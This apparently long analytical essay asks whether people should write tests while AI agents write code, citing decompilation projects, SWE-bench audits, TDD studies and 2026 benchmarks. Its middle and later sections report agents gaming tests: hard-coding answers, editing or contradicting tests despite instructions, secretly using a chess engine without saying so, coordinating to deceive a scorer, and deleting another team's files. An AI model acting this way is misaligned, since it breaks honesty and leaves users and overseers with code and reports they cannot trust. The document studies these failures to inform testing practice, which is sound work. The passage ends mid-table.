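Maurice Heumann had no test suite when he and other hobbyists helping him used agents to decompile a 2009 shooting game, which means reconstructing its source code from the finished program. Heumann (2026) says in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that they mostly used Claude Sonnet 5, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and several OpenAI models.

Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but "semantically wrong" throughout. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones.

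Heumann blames the lack of a definition of "correct". The reviewer could consult the original game, but the team had also asked for modern, portable code, so the reviewer could not tell a fault from an intended improvement. The reviewer often accepted a change because the agent that made it had left a comment justifying it.

The team then dropped the improvements and added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte for byte. The agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched exactly, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. Functions that don't match aren't necessarily wrong, since different instructions can do the same thing.

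The original game was available from the first day, but the agents did not stay on course until somebody turned it into a clear pass-or-fail check. To do that, the team first had to decide what counted as the same as the original.

### What existed beforehand

Every one of these projects began with a detailed record of the right behaviour.

| Project | Tests that already existed | Program to compare with or copy |
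|---|---|---|
| C compiler | GCC's torture tests and other compiler suites | GCC |
| JustHTML | html5lib-tests | html5ever |
| Willison's port | html5lib-tests | JustHTML |
| vinext | The Next.js suite | Next.js |
| 2009 game | None | The original game |

People had spent years on these materials. The developers of an earlier Python parser started html5lib-tests, and the developers of html5ever relied on it long before agents did. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls the original program an "answer key" for this work, and says many of the recent successes with old games came from finishing decompilations that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years.

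Faulkner also points out that Next.js appears throughout the material that models train on, so Claude could explain its functions without inventing anything. He credits his success to a well-documented target, a thorough test suite, a solid tool to build on and a capable model. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any of these had been missing.

Rebuilding software is valuable in itself because companies often need to move a program to another language or replace an old system, and they can use its current behaviour as the oracle. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. One of the review's conclusions is that AI is taking over the manual work of rewriting and translating software. Lattner expects design and judgement to become more important as a result.

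### New software

Willison concludes from his port that an agent will very probably succeed if someone can "reduce a problem to a robust test suite". New software has no earlier version to compare with and no suite that people have improved over the years, so producing that suite is a large part of the work.

JustHTML, an HTML parser, has about 3,000 lines of code and more than 8,500 tests, or nearly three tests per line. It is an extreme case, because an HTML parser must handle every kind of broken page in a prescribed way, and most software could be built with far fewer tests. But hardly any team would write even a tenth as many before it had a working product. If a team wrote only a few dozen, the model would have to infer the rest of the required behavior from the description and its general knowledge.

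*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a program and its documentation but no tests. The agents tend to put all their code in a single file, unlike human programmers. They can still check their code's behaviour against the original program, but it doesn't show them how to structure the code. That structure matters if people or agents have to extend the code later.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also takes away the program. Agents start with a requirements document, a description of the interface and an empty folder, and must pass every hidden test. Of the 121 failed attempts that received a full grade, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, so the agents usually understood most of the requirements but got a few behaviours wrong. Visible tests might have helped them correct these errors, but the benchmark did not try that. Its tasks also come from existing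 open-source projects, so somebody had already worked out the requirements in detail.

Much everyday programming falls between a rebuild and a new product. A team adds a feature or fixes a fault in software that already has a test suite, so it needs only a few new tests for the behaviour that will change. A person decides what the new behaviour should be, and the existing suite helps protect the rest. TDFlow covers this situation, and the case for supplying tests to a model is best supported here.

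For a new product, someone has to make those decisions from scratch. If the shop moved its checkout to another programming language, it could run thousands of old orders through both versions and compare the fees. But it would have no old orders to consult when introducing loyalty points, so someone would have to decide whether customers earn points on the price before or after a discount, and what happens to the points when they return an item. An agent could build the scheme quickly once someone had thought of these cases and it had tests for them.

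## How reliable are the tests that people write?

Suppose the shop awards points on the price after discounts, and someone writes tests for that rule. If the tests check only that an undiscounted order of 30 earns 30 points, they are too loose, because code that ignores discounts will pass. If they call a function named `points_after_discount`, they are too narrow, because a program that calculates the points correctly but has no function of that name will fail. In Kaner's terms, loose tests lead to misses and narrow tests to false alarms, and one suite can have both problems.

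SWE-bench Verified gives the best evidence of how often this happens with tests written by people. Dozens of agents have attempted its issues, so researchers can compare the patches that passed the tests with the fixes the projects adopted.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Researchers had already found loose tests in HumanEval, an older and simpler benchmark. It has 164 handwritten programming tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generated about 80 times as many tests for the same tasks and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. A test set 47 times smaller than the EvalPlus one worked about as well, so the improvement came mostly from a few well-chosen inputs.

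Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did something similar for SWE-bench in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each issue, then ran them on the project's own fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers inspected the code.

One issue concerned seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The project's test had missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists no longer had the same length. The patch passed the project's test but failed when only x had a missing value.

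Yu and colleagues found 26 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too loose. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those issues, and 92 of them (16%) were wrong. They probably missed other cases, because they could examine only issues that at least one agent had solved. The effect on overall scores was small. The leading agent's score fell from 55% to 53.6%, and part of that drop came from a separate fault in how the benchmark read its test logs.

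Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full suite, 7.8% of the patches failed. The projects already had tests that caught these faults, so the problem was the benchmark's selection of tests rather than the work of the people who wrote them.

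The researchers then looked for faults that the developers' tests might have missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, asked GPT-4o mini for tests that would pass on the agent's patch and fail on the original fix, or the other way round. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
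|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed even the full developer suites. In one, an agent had to stop the mathematics library SymPy from rejecting valid points in a certain mode. It switched off the check in that mode, so the library accepted invalid points too. From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by roughly 6 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the sample is small.

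The 51 undecided cases matter more for deciding who should write tests. In one, the charting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure in a particular format. The agent's patch stopped the crash but left part of the figure empty after loading, while the original fix kept that part available. It was unclear from the issue which behaviour the maintainers wanted. A person could have settled this by adding a test, but only after noticing the choice.

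In both studies, models wrote the tests that exposed gaps in the human-written ones. But the project's own fix served as the reference for correct behavior, an advantage that the author of a new feature lacks.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's 2026 audit looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct code. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

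One task was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would show type information. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. An agent that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail before the tests had checked anything. In another task, the developers had fixed three issues in one SymPy function at once. The benchmark described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

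The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer flaws of this kind, because o3 solved them reliably.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, in the web framework Django, required an option called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1. The score for that task therefore depended on the model's memory of Django as well as its programming ability.

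### Tests written for one fix

The developers wrote these tests to make sure that a fix they had finished worked and kept working. A benchmark uses the same tests to judge every other possible fix, which is much harder, so the developers had not necessarily done a poor job.

When developers submit a fix with its tests, they normally check only that the new code passes and the old code fails. A suite can meet both conditions and still be too loose, too narrow or both.

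Knowing the fix also influences which tests people write. They tend to choose inputs that might break their own code, but another implementation may fail on different inputs. Their tests may also call functions that exist only in their version, or check everything they changed along with the fix, as in the SymPy case.

Someone who writes the tests first avoids part of this problem, because there is no finished code whose details could influence the tests. But they have to anticipate mistakes in code they haven't seen. A programmer who planned to remove gaps from x and y together might not think to test a gap in x alone.

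If people write the tests and models write the code, though, the model can read the tests and would create a function called `get_annotation`. A narrow test might restrict the design but would seldom cause the model to fail. Reading a loose suite doesn't help in the same way, because the model can't learn from it about a case it leaves out. Loose tests are therefore the greater danger under this proposal.

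People sometimes write tests for code they have not seen. For *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020) wrote tests to grade programs by hundreds of participants. They wrote 52 tests for a task about steering a vehicle around a grid and 48 for one about scoring a game of bowling. Both suites ran every statement in the researchers' own solutions. They detected 82% and 94% of deliberately introduced faults (their mutation scores), though a few of the missed faults may not have changed the program's behaviour. When a participant's program failed a test because of a trivial error, the researchers corrected the program.

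These are good results, but the tasks were small exercises with written requirements. A product team would have a much larger program to test, and often a less clear idea of what it should do.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the test results with project maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

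The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved received an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

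These rejections are direct evidence that wrong code passed the tests only where maintainers found that a patch did not solve the issue or broke other code. In other cases, maintainers objected that a patch was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour do not check. Someone who treats the implementation as a black box might ignore those complaints about style, although the agents that built Carlini's C compiler struggled to extend their own code.

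The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. METR expects better instructions to remove many of the objections. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might do better.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches by showing the maintainers 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. This result is compatible with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks because the two audits checked different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether particular rejected patches were acceptable, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. Narrow tests probably affect a minority of the issues but cause many of the failures that remain once models become good at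 the rest.

### What it costs people to write tests first

Better tests also take time to write. Most of the evidence on how much time comes from studies of TDD in which people wrote both the tests and the code. In *An Initial Investigation of Test Driven Development in Industry* (2003), Boby George and Laurie Williams had 24 professional programmers write a small bowling program in pairs. Some pairs used TDD, while the others designed and coded the program before testing it. The TDD pairs' programs passed 18% more of the researchers' tests, but the pairs took 16% longer.

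The extra time alone might explain the better results, as George notes in *Analysis and Quantification of Test Driven Development Approach*, the 2002 thesis that describes this work. The comparison was also uneven because most of the other pairs wrote no worthwhile automated tests, even though the researchers had told them to.

Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues (2008) studied larger projects at Microsoft and IBM, as InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009) reports. They compared four teams that used TDD with teams on similar projects that did not. The measure was defect density, meaning the number of defects found before release relative to the amount of code. Kelly, in *Study on benefits of TDD*, lists the results by team:

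| Team using TDD | Defect density, compared with a similar team |
|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 39% lower |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% lower |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% lower |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 91% lower |

The teams estimated that test-driven development (TDD) added 15% to 35% to initial development time, but they thought lower maintenance costs made up for this. However, the teams differed in more than their use of TDD, and nobody assigned the method at random. Maximilien and Williams had earlier reported about 50% fewer defects and little loss of productivity on an IBM team. That team had replaced an informal approach to testing with a disciplined one, so the improvement may have come from testing more carefully, regardless of whether the tests were written before the code.

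Santos and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of test-driven development (TDD), whose results ranged from 39% worse quality with TDD to 267% better. The most favourable results tended to come from case studies. Most of the studies compared TDD with writing the tests after the whole program was finished.

In their own 12 experiments, Santos and colleagues compared TDD with a more similar method. The 411 participants, from four companies and eight universities, worked in short cycles under both methods, but under the alternative they wrote each test just after the code. Quality was slightly higher when the test came second, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (2018) had pooled earlier experiments and found a slight advantage for TDD. Both results concern people who were new to TDD, and neither suggests that the order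 matters much for them.

*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) analysed detailed logs of 39 professionals working on small programming tasks. Whether people wrote the test or the code first had no important influence on quality, but short, steady development cycles did go with better code. Shortening the cycle from about 50 minutes to 8 corresponded to a gain of up to 14 points on a 100-point quality scale. This is only a correlation, and the factors in the study explained a small part of the differences between programs.

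### Which findings carry over to models?

The estimate of 15% to 35% more time is a poor guide to how much time the proposal would take, because it measures what TDD added to a person's usual work, which already included writing the code and usually some tests. Suppose a feature takes ten hours without TDD and twelve with it, and four of those twelve go into the tests. If a model writes the implementation, the person still spends four hours on tests, not just the two that TDD added. The whole job becomes faster, but tests now take up most of the human time, which makes it more tempting to have the model write them too.

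The benefits of short cycles may not carry over to models either. Fucci and colleagues suggest that small steps improve a programmer's focus and flow, but there is no reason to assume that a model needs the same help. Careful testing should still catch faults, since that does not depend on who wrote the code.

Writing tests first may help people understand requirements or notice missing ones, but this remains largely untested. Fucci and colleagues gave participants fixed requirements at the start, which left them little to decide, and acknowledge that their study could not detect this benefit. If the benefit exists, it should remain when a model writes the code. Writing tests first may also lead people to write more of them, as undergraduates did in the controlled experiment in *Effectiveness of Test First Approach to Programming*.

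We also can't tell from the TDD experiments whether the participants' own tests were any good, because researchers usually judged the finished programs with a separate suite that the participants had not written. A programmer who had tested only one case could still have handled the others correctly because they understood the task. When a model writes the code, the person's unwritten knowledge no longer fills gaps in the tests.

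## Do models do the task, or only pass the tests?

A coding agent's goal is often to pass the tests, which is narrower than making the program work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In programming, the reward often depends on passing tests. Users set a similar goal when they tell the agent to continue until the tests pass. Code that passes can earn the reward and satisfy the instruction without doing what whoever wrote the tests intended.

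This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited such loopholes from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Overfitting and test gaming

Suppose the online shop gives an agent one test to check that a discount reduces the points a customer earns, and another to check that returning an item takes its points away. The agent's code passes both. But when a customer returns a discounted item, the code deducts points for the full price. The agent made an honest attempt at the task but overfitted, which means its code works on the tested cases and fails on one the tests left out.

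An agent gaming the tests would instead write code that recognises the two orders and returns the expected answers, without implementing a working points scheme.

Both programs pass the tests the agent could see and fail a hidden test of a discounted return. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't treat this pattern as proof of gaming. It counts a solution as gaming only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that could not work more generally. The shop's customers lose points either way, but the owner needs to know whether the agent overfitted or gamed the tests. An agent that overfitted may only need a clearer description, while gaming is a reason to distrust the agent's other work.

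### A gap between visible and hidden tests

Suppose the owner has 60 tests for the points scheme, shows the agent 40 and keeps 20 back. The gap is the share of visible tests that the code passes minus the share of hidden tests that it passes. The agent produces two versions:

| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 of 40 (100%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 25 points |
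| Version B | 38 of 40 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points |

An owner who saw only the visible results would choose version A, but version B did better on the hidden tests. The hidden results are the better guide to cases the agent wasn't shown, provided the hidden tests resemble what customers do. Twenty tests are too few to be sure that B is better, since A's 15 passes out of 20 are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. But A's five failures are enough to show that its 100% on the visible tests overstated how well it works.

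The owner can read those failures to find out what went wrong. If the owner then gives the five tests to the agent, they become visible tests, and passing them later is much weaker evidence that the code does the task. The owner would need new hidden tests to measure the gap again.

### How large the gap gets

Zhao and colleagues measured this gap on 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, which took the researchers about 1,500 lines, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combined those features in ways the specification required. The researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several models with downloadable weights.

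Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests clearly distinguished good programs from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Weaker models generally had larger gaps.

The gap also tended to grow with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs did badly and some large ones did well. They attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of tests of single features.

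Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from overfitting, although the paper calls all of it reward hacking. One database program passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of its hidden ones because it handled each kind of query separately and could not combine them. Deliberate gaming was rare. In the most extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a C compiler produced a program that stored the right answers instead. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

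The same run had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the versions kept the fake because it passed more of the visible tests. A team that automatically accepts whatever passes the most tests could make the same choice.

Giving the agents more visible tests, including some that combined features, had mixed results. It cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, widened it on the C compiler by 25 points, and made little difference on several other tasks. The extra tests seem to help when an agent could have handled a combination of features but did not know it mattered, and much less when the combination is too hard for it.

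Zhao and colleagues also tested the compiler that Carlini's agents had built without using their benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the single-feature tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. GCC's well-known torture suite, which the agents had relied on, contains only valid programs, so the agents didn't need to game the tests for this gap to appear. About half of the hidden tests came from that suite, so the 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler works.

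### When a test contradicts the task

Hidden tests can't easily show how often a model games tests on purpose. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this more directly in *ImpossibleBench* by giving models tests that no correct program could pass. They used 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and had a model alter the tests in one of two ways. The first changed a single expected value. In the shop example, a test would then require a shipping fee on an order of 50. The second added a contradiction, so one test would require a fee on that order and another would require free shipping.

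The models had instructions to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore violated these instructions. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with a contradiction.

Regarding the tests as the real source code, as Turnbull does, offers at most a partial defence of the 76%. A changed expected value could count as a changed requirement, which the model was right to follow, but this reasoning doesn't work for the contradictory tests, and even for a changed value the model had instructions to report the conflict. People do write mistaken tests, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. If the shop's owner mistypes an expected fee and the agent quietly makes the test pass instead of reporting the conflict, the error ends up in the checkout.

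These models are now more than a year old, and their rates say little about current ones. The conditions that changed the rates are more useful. All the figures below are for contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench issues | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
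| A way to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench issues | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench issues | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts instead of one | SWE-bench issues | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Strictly worded instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's gaming of the tests on short problems but did much less in large projects. Offering a formal way to give up worked better in large projects, although it had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that instructions had a similar limit when 22 models did cybersecurity exercises. Instructions that forbade cheating, listed banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more when given them.

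Access to the tests also affected how often models cheated. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, the rate fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated that way, and less with OpenAI's models, which had other ways to pass.

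### Keeping tests out of the model's reach

Human-written tests protect a project only if the model cannot change them. The simplest safeguard is to keep a copy the model cannot access and use it for the final check. TDFlow, which blocked edits to the tests, had only 7 cases of test gaming in 800 runs. When a new requirement means a test must change, a person can approve that edit separately.

Locking the test suite neither prevents nor detects code that fits only the visible examples, so the owner also has to keep some tests hidden. This creates two problems for the proposal that people write only the tests.

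First, a model can't learn a requirement from a test it never sees. If the rule about discounted returns appears only in a hidden test, the model has to guess it, and the owner learns nothing about the quality of its work from a failure. The rule must therefore also appear in a written specification or follow from one. But then the tests are no longer the only statement of what people want, and the strong claim requires them to be.

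Tests that are too narrow do little harm while the model can read them, but once they are hidden, correct code may fail them. Hidden tests therefore need to be fairer than visible ones. They should check results that a customer could observe, and somebody should compare each test with the specification before using it to judge the code.

Hiding tests from an agent can also be harder than moving a file. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. Most programming agents have no reason to go that far, but they could still find a hidden test on a computer they can search.

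### Is this still a problem with the best models?

An owner might reply that these precautions are out of date because the best models now rarely cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives this reply some support. It reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal supplies several of the figures:

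| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's rates include both test gaming and cases where an agent reaches its goal by crossing a boundary it should have respected, such as deleting another team's files to free up space. The individual figures are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

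Even so, a difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. The reply holds only for particular models, not for AI models in general or for all of a company's models, since Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A team that switches to a cheaper model, or whose coding tool does so automatically, could go from rare cheating to frequent cheating while its tests still pass. Even at a 0.8% risk per task, an agent that did 100 tasks like Gray Swan's would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

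A low rate in one set of tests may also not carry over to another. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one at the top of Gray Swan's table, to show its own ability at chess. In all 20 attempts, it took its moves from a chess program on the computer and did not mention this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", it did not do this in any of five further attempts. Hoang suggests that the model may have read the original wording differently rather than cheated. Either way, someone writing a specification faces the same problem, because one vague phrase produced the wrong behaviour every time.

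Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A team that runs many agents on shared code, as Carlini did, would have to both reject a cheat and remove it from the shared record.

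It is hard to say how much of this happens in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so they don't give a rate. Many cases probably go unnoticed. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for gaming in the records of SWE-bench tasks, the models caught 42% to 65% of it. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one.

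## What goes wrong when one model writes the code and then its tests?

Locked and hidden tests help only if they were written by someone other than the agent that wrote the code. Developers often ask the same agent to write a feature and then test it. Even if the agent makes an honest attempt at both, the same mistake can end up in the code and the tests, so the tests pass. This can happen in two ways.

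The online shop's rule that orders of 50 or more ship free doesn't specify whether to subtract discounts first. The manager means the amount the customer pays, so an order of 52 with a discount of 4 comes to 48, and the customer should pay for shipping. A model that goes by the price before the discount will write code that ships this order free. If it later writes a test from the same rule, it may misread the rule the same way (a shared misreading) and expect free shipping, even if it never looks at the code.

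The other way is anchoring, in which the model copies its expected results from the existing code. A model may understand "50 or more" but still type ">" instead of ">=" by mistake. When it then tests the function, it reads the code and writes a test that enforces the mistake by expecting the shop to charge a fee on an order of 50.

Hiding the code from the test's author prevents anchoring on the code, but it doesn't help if the code and the test share the same misreading of a rule. Fixing that requires a clearer rule or an author who reads the rule differently.

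### Why independence matters

Suppose the shop's program has 100 behaviours and the code is wrong on 10 of them. Two authors each write one test per behaviour, and both suites run every line of the code. Each author misunderstands 10 behaviours. Only 1 of author A's misunderstandings matches an error in the code, compared with 8 of author B's.

| | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught (fault-revealing tests) | 9 | 2 |
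| Faults confirmed (fault-enforcing tests) | 1 | 8 |
| Correct behaviours rejected (invalid tests) | 9 | 2 |
| Tests that fail | 18 | 4 |

Test writers A and B are equally knowledgeable and their suites have the same coverage, but A's suite catches 9 faults and B's catches 2. On the first run, 96 of B's tests pass, compared with 82 of A's, so a team that judged the suites by coverage and passing tests would choose B's, the worse one.

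A's overlap of 1 is what chance would produce on average. If A's mistakes are unrelated to the code's, each of the code's 10 faults has a 10% chance of being among them. The example leaves out the possibility that two authors misunderstand the same behaviour in different ways. The test would then fail and at least draw attention to the right place.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from comparing programs with other programs rather than with tests. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on each output, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the teams make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile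 interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

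Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the overlap on 224 programming-contest problems, with 12 models that were mostly small or a generation old. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, independent failures would overlap on about

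F₁ × F₂ ÷ T

tests, which is the calculation behind author A's overlap of 1. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs overlapped significantly more than this, and on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, 72% did. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

These results compare programs with other programs. Tests may share fewer failures with programs, because some of the shared failures came from slow methods or running out of memory, and a test author can know the right answer to a problem without having a fast way to compute it.

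Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, come closer to the question. They gave models short requests for small functions, each of which left out an unusual case. For example, a request for a function that keeps a number between two limits did not mention what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 drafts, and 30 were faulty. Sonnet then wrote tests without seeing any of the code:

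| What the test author had | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request and an instruction to test invalid input and edge cases | 18 |
| The full rules in one paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 |

The test author worked from the same request that produced the code and overlooked the same cases that the code failed to handle. Anchoring can't explain these oversights, because the test author had no code to copy. Writing more tests did little to correct them.

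When a rule is missing rather than misread, models also fill the gap in the same way each time. In another task, a function turned positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. Three separately generated test suites all tried 0 and expected an error, but the reference solution returned an empty string.

The researchers chose requests with gaps, so a team with careful specifications should expect a much smaller difference than the one between 0 and 30. On eight tasks where the hard part was a well-described algorithm, they found no faults in 45 programs. The experiment fits the weak claim, that people should decide the expected results, because the full rules contained decisions that the model could not reliably guess. Having a model write its own list of rules from the request gave only part of the benefit.

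### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured what happens when the test author sees the code. The study used Python tasks from three benchmarks: HumanEval+, which adds the EvalPlus tests to HumanEval; MBPP, a set of 974 basic problems; and BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 harder tasks use 139 software libraries. The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

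The researchers needed programs with faults that were not too obvious, and selected them as follows:

1. Each model wrote ten programs for each task from its description.
2. The researchers ran the benchmark's own tests and kept the programs that gave a wrong answer, leaving out those that crashed.
3. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the tests.
4. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

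The models then wrote tests from the task description, from the faulty code, or from both, each time in a fresh session. They could fix tests that would not run, but could not change tests to make them pass. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests revealed it, with the benchmark's reference solution taken as correct.

In a further condition, the researchers imitated an ordinary coding session. The model received the description, the faulty program stood in the conversation as its answer, and the user then asked for tests. These suites detected about 14% of the faults, while suites written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did worse with the code in view:

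| Model | Loss from adding the code to the description | Loss from testing in the same session as the code |
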